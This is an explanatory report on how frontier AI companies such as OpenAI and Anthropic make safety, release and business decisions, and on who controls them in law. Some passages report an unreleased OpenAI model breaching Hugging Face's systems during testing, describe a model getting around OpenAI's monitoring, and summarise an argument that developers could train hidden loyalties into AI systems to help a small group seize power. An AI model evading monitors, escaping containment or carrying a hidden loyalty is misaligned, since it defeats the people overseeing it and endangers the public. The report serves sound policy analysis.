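# How frontier AI companies make decisions, who can steer them, and what this means for society's preparedness

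## Who decides what inside a frontier AI company?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the day. By that definition, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly qualify in 2026, and Meta and xAI train models not far behind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with a published safety policy, including Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the much smaller Magic. A company can publish such a policy without being near the frontier, and the list includes no Chinese companies, although several build strong models.

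To train a model, engineers start with a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, feed it enormous amounts of text and other data, and let an algorithm adjust the numbers until the program predicts the data well. Later they usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing software, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring approaches more likely. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file and can afford the computers can run the model without the company's monitoring.

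Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, including for research on later models, whether or not the public can use the model. Release gives outsiders access, usually through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The company can restrict or end this access. If it instead releases an open-weight model, people can download the weights and keep them, and the company cannot take them back.

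### From plan to retirement

OpenAI, for example, has published its division of roles in an appendix to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the same appendix.

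Research leads usually propose training a new model, and top management decides, since a large run takes computing power that other projects could use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies mainly to deployments, so an ordinary training run can start without an opinion from the safety advisory group. The exceptions concern danger during development. If OpenAI forecasts a severe risk before release, staff pick a checkpoint (a saved, partly trained version of the model) for review. If a model reaches Critical, the higher of the framework's two capability thresholds, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards while still developing it. At the lower threshold, High, most safeguards against misuse can wait until release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before staff continue any frontier reinforcement learning run,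 but OpenAI was still working on the framework that would make this a rule.

Testing comes next and overlaps with training. Staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers, using a version that rarely refuses requests so that the results show what a determined attacker could extract. They send a report to the advisory group, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or outside evaluation. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. These decisions take considerable judgement. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was preparing a model called Astra. Based on a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*,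 2026). Twenty-five days later, with more evidence, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

Then someone has to decide whether employees may use the model for real work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI says only that the advisory group "may" look at the determinations from these reviews. The older framework is firmer about one class of system. It covers agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that staff use only internally, if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones.

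The decision the public notices is who gets access to a model and how. A company can open a model to everyone, start with vetted customers and expand access later, or publish the weights. Product staff generally propose the form of access. At OpenAI, the advisory group then judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for that form of access and makes a recommendation to the chief executive.

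Security matters at every stage, because thieves can take model weights as soon as they exist. OpenAI lists encryption, logging and a requirement that several people approve access to unreleased weights. Management decides how much engineering time to spend on these protections, and that decision is contested. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian account of Reuters reporting from November 2026, five people familiar with the matter described staff warnings about overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on software tools. The warnings reached executives and the board. OpenAI responded that its most sensitive projects sit in separate, restricted systems and that the shared code repository does not hold the weights. One source told Reuters that in August the company had moved about a quarter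 of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

OpenAI has promised to publish test results and its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where it sees a need. Legal duties to report serious incidents set a minimum, but beyond that management has wide discretion to disclose more or less. For example, OpenAI published its August warning about Astra before any release, when its framework did not yet require it to publish anything.

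A pause can start much lower in the hierarchy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring software that alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, describes a control system that stops further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. The chief executive decides on a halt of weeks and presumably also on retiring a model, for which neither of OpenAI's frameworks has a procedure.

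The table shows the usual pattern. Its entries for who advises, who decides and who can reverse a decision are modeled on OpenAI's rules. The rules seldom specify who makes proposals, so the table lists the staff who would ordinarily do that work.

| Decision | Proposes | Advises | Decides | Can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to start or continue training | Research leads | Safety and security teams; advisory group if development itself looks dangerous | Chief executive or delegate | Board |
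| What to test | Safety team | Outside experts, at the company's invitation | Advisory group, for doubtful cases and deeper tests | Chief executive; board |
| Whether to use the model internally | Research and engineering teams | Safety reviewers; sometimes the advisory group | Chief executive or delegate | Board |
| Whom to give access | Product teams | Advisory group | Chief executive or delegate | Board |
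| How to secure it | Security team | Advisory group; outside auditors | Chief executive or delegate, who also controls the budget | Board |
| What to disclose | Safety and legal staff | Legal staff; advisory group | Chief executive or delegate, above the legal minimum | Board |
| When to pause or withdraw it | Staff who receive the alert; safety team | Advisory group, on a fast track if urgent | Staff on call for an immediate stop; chief executive for a lasting one | Board |

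### Who has the last word

Most of the rows end with the advisers and the board, so the terms on which they operate matter a lot. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms that leadership may renew. Leadership can also decide without the group, which according to the appendix has no power to "filibuster". The group does have a formal occasion to put its view on record, and under the framework OpenAI documents its reasoning. This gives the group some influence, though much less than a veto would, because a chief executive takes a personal risk by overriding a written warning.

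The safety team is a step further from the decision. In the 2023 trial version of its framework, OpenAI assigned a Preparedness team to run evaluations, forecast risks and report to the advisory group. The *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded this team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists. On either account, management could reorganise the people who produce the evidence. Management also pays for the safeguards. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

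The board has greater formal power, but uses it later in the process. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit in OpenAI's corporate structure, and covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni protested against their dismissal from the company's safety staff, writing to this committee, the advisory group and a Mission Advisory Council as the bodies responsible for oversight. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, but nothing in the appendix requires it to approve a release beforehand. Reversing a decision works well enough for a model behind an API, which the company can switch off, but it does little about weights that others have already downloaded or an accident that has already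 happened in a test. The directors also rely heavily on what management reports to them.

Leadership also has the final say over the rules, since proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework follow the same route as any other recommendation. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but left those safeguards to be specified later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap at the time. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first Astra warning, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Still, when it announced the revision, it already had a model that might have to meet the standard it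 was revising.

METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve policies. Mengesha notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all name decision bodies and the documents those bodies must see. A broad structure in which staff assess, executives decide and a higher body oversees is therefore common across companies, but the strength of the higher body depends on who owns and controls the company.

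### What can happen before release

The decisions a company makes before releasing a model also matter, because a dangerous model can do harm without being released. The UK government warned in 2023 that such a model could leak, be stolen, or go wrong in internal use. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No customer had access to the model, so the decisions that mattered were how to test it and how well to contain it during the test.

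Internal deployment can add to the exposure. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's staff can connect internally deployed models to the wider internet, the workplace chat service Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. Being able to read and change a company's code makes an assistant more useful, but also makes its mistakes more damaging. The Preparedness Framework describes a worse case, in which a model with strong cyber skills gets around OpenAI's monitoring and so weakens the company's ability to track every other risk.

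Other effects involve no accident. A model meets the framework's High threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One test for Critical is whether progress runs at five times the 2024 pace for several months, so that each new model generation takes about four weeks. A company could reach either level without releasing anything, and competitors, governments and the public would find out only when the next models appeared, unless the company told them sooner.

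Company policies cover this early period somewhat less well than they cover release. In METR's count, nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment. The count dates from December 2025, and at least Anthropic has since replaced its policy.

### From a company's decision to society's preparedness

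Societal resilience is a society's ability to prepare for, withstand, recover from and adapt to harms and shocks from advanced AI. A hospital, for example, could need this resilience if a new model found security flaws in software cheaply and quickly.

- **Prepare:** the hospital's software suppliers get early access to the model and fix the flaws it finds before attackers have a similar tool.
- **Withstand:** an AI-assisted attack gets through anyway, and the wards keep treating patients with paper charts and equipment on a separate network.
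- **Recover:** technicians rebuild the records from offline backups and cancel the stolen passwords.
- **Adapt:** regulators cut the time a hospital may take to install security updates, because a delay that was tolerable when flaws were hard to find no longer is.

Most of that work falls to people outside the AI company. Mengesha argues that company safety policies focus on preventing harm and on decisions within a single organisation, and do little to coordinate a response when prevention fails. He attributes this to incentives, since a company that slows down or pays for standby capacity bears the cost while everyone else shares the benefit. He argues from theory and does not measure how badly prepared anyone is, but the incentive he describes is familiar.

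The company still controls things that the hospital and its suppliers need, chiefly time and information. So a check on the company can help them, provided that two things happen. A rule or an overseer has to change a decision, and the changed decision has to change what society can prepare for. An advisory group that recommends a limited release which the chief executive had already planned has changed nothing. A board that delays a model by two months and keeps the reason secret has changed the decision, but the software suppliers have no more cause to hurry than before.

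OpenAI's staff assessed Astra against the company's threshold, and management chose to publish the resulting warning in August, more than three weeks before release. Security teams elsewhere could have used those weeks to look for flaws in their own systems, but the announcement alone is not evidence that they did.

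## Why do these decisions matter beyond the company?

A few executives can decide to withhold a model, but their decision affects many people outside the company. Cloud companies have built data centres to meet one developer's orders, and thousands of businesses run software on its models. The same executives negotiate with the governments that might regulate them. They also decide who may use an unreleased model to build the next one, which could matter more than the financial effects.

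### The money behind a frontier developer

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine because the company had to publish them before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) reports that it earned $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts the third quarter at about $16.96 billion. OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts. A source told Reuters in October that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September. Both figures come from unnamed sources, so OpenAI's revenue remains uncertain.

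Anthropic's largest expense is compute, meaning chips, data centres and the power to run them. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27% of this went on serving customers, and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. On these estimates, the company spends most of its compute budget on developing new models rather than running the finished ones that bring in its revenue.

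Anthropic has promised to spend far more. The *New York Times* counted agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some of that spending depends on conditions, such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, counted only cloud agreements and arrived at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. That total includes $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity.

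Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. That is about one and a half times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic held roughly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised about $105 billion in November, which together would cover a little over two years of payments. So the contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

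Customers have made no equivalent promise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend $10 million or more. Even if each of those 250 spent only the minimum, they would account for $2.5 billion of roughly $35 billion in annual revenue, and their actual share is surely much larger. Anthropic also depends heavily on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, and Amazon and Google also own shares in it.

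Anthropic's November listing raised $81.3 billion from 980 million shares at $83 each. This was the largest initial sale on record, although SpaceX's June offering reached $85.7 billion after its banks used an option to sell extra shares. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion on the shares then outstanding, or $1.8 trillion including shares that employees and others have rights to receive. Headlines about a $2 trillion company were based on this wider count and the day's highest prices. The shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November, which valued the company at about $1.4 trillion on the narrower count.

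### How a delay reaches suppliers, customers and investors

That day's price came just after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay. The company had moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. It had also paused the general release of some new models. Scripps News quotes Amodei calling the delays "costly".

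A six-week delay would hardly affect suppliers. Anthropic would still owe them the same money, and it could presumably use some of its training capacity to serve paying customers, since it draws on one pool of computing power for everything and says that customers want more than it has. But Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if a long delay cost it customers, it would order less for the following years. Google could probably find other uses for the machines, but that would be harder for Nscale and Lambda, smaller cloud companies from which Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $86 billion of Nvidia chips.

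A delay makes customers wait longer for an improvement, whereas withdrawing a model already in use forces every business that built a product on it to move to another model, test the product again and accept whatever the new model does worse. Many customers pay by use, so they can easily move to a rival when they have to switch anyway. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 and then grew by only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to disappointing Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though he notes that others blame the season. If he is right, customers respond within months when a company falls behind, and executives considering a delay will know this.

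Investors respond to these decisions within minutes. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a pause in releasing its next model, adding nearly $200 billion to its value. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) linked the rise to the news. However, *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches) notes that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy its shares. The October prospectus had also disclosed a training delay of more than a month. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors reward caution, but it does suggest that they don't automatically punish it, at least when the delay is short and the company still has products to sell.

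Shareholders who disliked a longer delay could not vote it down on their own, because Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes. But these shareholders could sell, and a low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Anthropic needs a lot of money to meet its contracts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". A delay would test that promise better if it lowered the share price than if the price rose at the same time.

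### Campaign money and access to officials

AI companies and their leaders also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that can raise unlimited sums, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. The group wants a single national AI law to replace separate state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI safety bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into groups of its own. Ordinary lobbying costs less. In 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each.

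A campaign group can affect a law without winning an election. Other legislators who see the advertisements against Bores may decide that a safety bill isn't worth the trouble. It's hard to say how often this happens, because nobody records the bills that legislators choose not to write. The companies disagree with each other, and Anthropic donated to the side that wants more rules.

Information probably gives executives more influence than donations do. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that companies have supplied most of what the public knows about frontier models and their risks. The Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, and in September Anthropic and several competitors signed an agreement with the president to do so. Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined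 a federal law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development. To judge whether those limits are too loose or too strict, officials need to know how fast unreleased models are improving, and they have to get most of that information from the companies.

The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to this arrangement in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit that slows every company equally would tend to keep the leader in front, whatever its motives. But Amodei's proposals would also bind Anthropic, and he has not got his way. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, openly disagreed with the call to slow down.

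### The dispute over military use of Claude

Anthropic's relations with the administration had already broken down once that year, over who sets the limits on military use of a commercial model. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of people inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

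Amodei gave the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, since the government can buy records of people's movements and browsing, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life at little cost. The department replied that it had no interest in either use, but objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. This objection has some merit, because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. However, the two sides disagreed about uses that are legal now but that a later legislature might well forbid, and a contract that allows any lawful use gives no protection against those.

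On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on American systems. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons. Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the measures while the case continued, finding that the government had probably punished the company unlawfully for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington, hearing a separate challenge under another statute, declined to suspend the designation while it considered that case.

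The government turned to a severe penalty within a day of Anthropic's refusal, but Anthropic kept refusing. The two continued to deal with each other, as the September agreement shows, but the dispute showed other developers what consequences they might face for refusing.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A company can also gain a strategic advantage from a model it never releases to customers. AI research is largely writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. If a new model does some of that work, the company finishes the next, more capable model sooner, and that model may do even more of the work. This cycle is called recursive self-improvement.

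AI companies track how much their models contribute to AI research in different ways. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Neither claim is a measure of how much faster the research goes. A model could lead a quarter of the tasks and save little time if the remaining tasks are the slow ones.

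Until the autumn, there was no good outside evidence that research had doubled in speed. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic judged more likely to be too high than too low. In May, METR had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case on the risks of automated research, partly because it had relied on a weak staff survey (METR, 2026).

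METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The claim covers well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether the model has succeeded. The estimates vary a good deal with the method:

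| What the estimate covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4x |
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model | About 12x |

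Both kinds of figure can be right, although the last row looks absurd beside the others. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole project then takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/12 of the original time, which equals one half when *s* is about 55%. Staff could therefore be 12 times as productive on a little over half the work while the company moves only twice as fast, because people would still be waiting for experiments and making decisions at the old speed. Staff also quite likely overestimate the benefit. The 12x figure, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, comes from informal polls and interviews.

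METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders could hardly have found this for themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) observes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear when the comparison includes models that Anthropic trained between July and October and had not released.

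There are good reasons for caution about the result. It covers one company over about a year, so it is weak evidence of whether a doubling will last. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which is plausible but leaves nobody able to check the work. METR also saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said that its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it learned more. Still, an outside assessor has now found a doubling.

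How much a faster pace helps the leading company depends on whether its rivals speed up too. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rival. If only the leader doubles its pace, its lead grows each year by twelve months of progress at the old pace. If both double their pace and the rival stays three months behind, the gap in ability still grows, because the leader now makes six months of old-pace progress in three. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. At the faster pace, those leads represent larger differences in ability than they did in 2024.

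This also means that if a company withholds a model from the public out of caution but lets its own researchers use it, the company's research speeds up while rivals and outside defenders wait. Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, which is a small concession but rightly addresses internal use.

### Could a small group use AI to take power?

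Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that such an advantage could let a few people seize control of a state illegitimately, by breaking or escaping the legal limits on power. These people could be company executives, a head of state, military leaders or some combination.

1. People who seize power today need many helpers, who can refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and experts, so that fewer helpers are necessary.
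3. Those who control the AI can determine whom it obeys. A leader might openly demand loyal systems, or a developer might train in a hidden loyalty that survives after the army or civil service adopts the system.
4. For a time, a few people might have far better AI than everyone else for hacking, weapons design and strategy.
5. A small group could therefore take power without the broad cooperation that it would have needed before.

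A seizure of power can fail when people refuse to carry it out. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. There is much less evidence that AI could replace such people. Writing software under supervision is very different from controlling a city, and METR's findings concern tasks with clear answers. But even partial replacement would matter, because a government that could watch its opponents without thousands of informers would no longer depend on those informers' willingness to cooperate.

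Whether anyone can give an AI system a hidden loyalty and keep it hidden depends largely on who has access to training and who inspects the result. Inside a frontier developer, a small group of staff controls both. Conspirators in that group would have to get past colleagues who read the same code and logs and could stop them. If AI systems took over more of that work, fewer people would be in a position to stop a conspiracy.

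Competition is the strongest reason to doubt that a few people would have far better AI than anyone else. Several companies have models of similar strength, so a plotter in one of them would face governments and rivals with tools only a few months older. Open-weight models also help, because nobody can take them away from the people who would resist. But having the weights doesn't give those people data centres, and Anthropic's contracts show how expensive those are. A lead of a few months could also become decisive if research keeps accelerating, though the evidence for such acceleration comes from one company.

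State power is a strong reason to doubt that a company could carry out a coup alone. Governments have armies and courts, and they can cut off a supplier overnight, as Anthropic found in February. This doesn't apply to a coup from inside the government, where the company could be one of the helpers who refuse to take part. The uses that Anthropic excluded, mass surveillance and weapons that fire without a human decision, are among those that would make human helpers less necessary. Here competition weakens the safeguard, because a government with several capable suppliers can turn to another when one refuses. One company's refusal is therefore effective only if the others insist on the same limits.

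## Who controls the companies in law?

Under American company law, the board of directors has the legal right to make a company's decisions, such as refusing a contract or holding back a model. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and can overrule anyone below it. Control therefore depends on who chooses the directors and whose interests they must serve. A charity chooses OpenAI's directors. At Anthropic, that power is divided between a trust and the founders, while at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI), it belongs to one or two founders whose shares carry extra votes.

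### What directors owe, and to whom

The shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors, who owe the company and its shareholders two main duties. Directors must inform themselves properly before they decide (the duty of care), and they must not put their own interests first (the duty of loyalty). In Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are incorporated, judges rarely second-guess directors who have met both duties. A board could therefore delay a dangerous model and defend the delay on commercial grounds, since an accident would bring lawsuits and frighten customers.

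Courts can overrule directors who openly put another purpose ahead of the shareholders. The founder and the chief executive of craigslist, a classified advertising site, together held most of its shares. As directors, they adopted a takeover defence to protect its community spirit from eBay, a minority shareholder. In 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down the defence, holding that the directors of a for-profit company cannot deliberately decline to maximise its value for shareholders. In 2024 the same court ruled that Meta's directors need not consider how the company's conduct harms its shareholders' other investments. A pension fund invested across the whole economy might lose more from a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks than it gains from one company's early release of a model, but under this ruling the company's directors can ignore that loss.

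Ordinary corporate law does require directors to pay some attention to safety. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people in 2015, a shareholder sued the directors, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI company who never asked for reports on dangerous capabilities could face a similar claim. But directors only have to make a good-faith effort to monitor, and a board that reads the reports and accepts the risk has generally met that duty.

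A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware's statute doesn't tell directors how much weight to give each interest. A decision satisfies the balancing duty if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that at least some people of sound judgement would approve. So a board could probably defend either releasing a risky model or holding it back.

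Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 30 November 2026, $2 million would have bought fewer than 19,000 shares, while 2% of the company would have cost about $28 billion. Many investment funds therefore qualify. A hospital attacked because of a hasty release does not, although it might have other claims, such as negligence. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public purpose. Shareholders with $2 million at stake may also be as likely to complain of too much caution as of too little.

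The legal form therefore protects directors who already want to be cautious but does little to make others cautious. It also gives outsiders little new information, since the statute requires only that the company report to its shareholders every two years on how it has promoted its purpose.

### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders and must use its assets for its stated purpose. Training models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take outside investment but capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and elected its own successors. The subsidiary's agreement warned investors to think of their money almost as a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 without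 getting a board seat or a vote.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave almost no details. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

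The directors had the legal power to do this, and nobody else could legally overrule them. Investors reportedly explored a lawsuit but had little basis for one. They had more leverage over the staff and computing power that OpenAI needed to keep operating. On Sunday night the board named a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, and it already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had broad rights to use its technology, so a new team there could have resumed much of the work.

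Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if employees left en masse. By Tuesday night the board had agreed to Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

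A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the episode concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. So the board lost even though its decision was lawful. The directors could have refused to resign, but they might then have controlled a company with no staff.

The directors caused some of this themselves, because they had not prepared Microsoft or the employees and their vague explanation gave people little reason to side with them. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes and had not told it in advance about the release of ChatGPT. Staff might have reacted differently had they heard this on the Friday. Dismissing a popular chief executive is also far more provocative than delaying one model by two months, which a board could probably do without losing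 its workforce. But if directors fear that they can't dismiss a chief executive, they will find it harder to get their orders followed.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed at OpenAI

Investors still wanted ordinary shares without a cap on returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California examined the plan. State attorneys general supervise charities because charities have no shareholders to defend their purpose. After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had also sued OpenAI, but in March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while his case continued.

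OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the right to more shares if the company's value rises enough over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. In return for not opposing the deal, the attorneys general obtained several commitments:

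- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' returns.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
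- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and only observes meetings of the company's board.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice before significant changes to its governance.

The rule that directors consider only the mission is stricter than Delaware's statute, which would let them weigh profit even in a decision about safety. The attorneys general can also take OpenAI to court if it breaks its commitments, an option that customers and neighbours lack.

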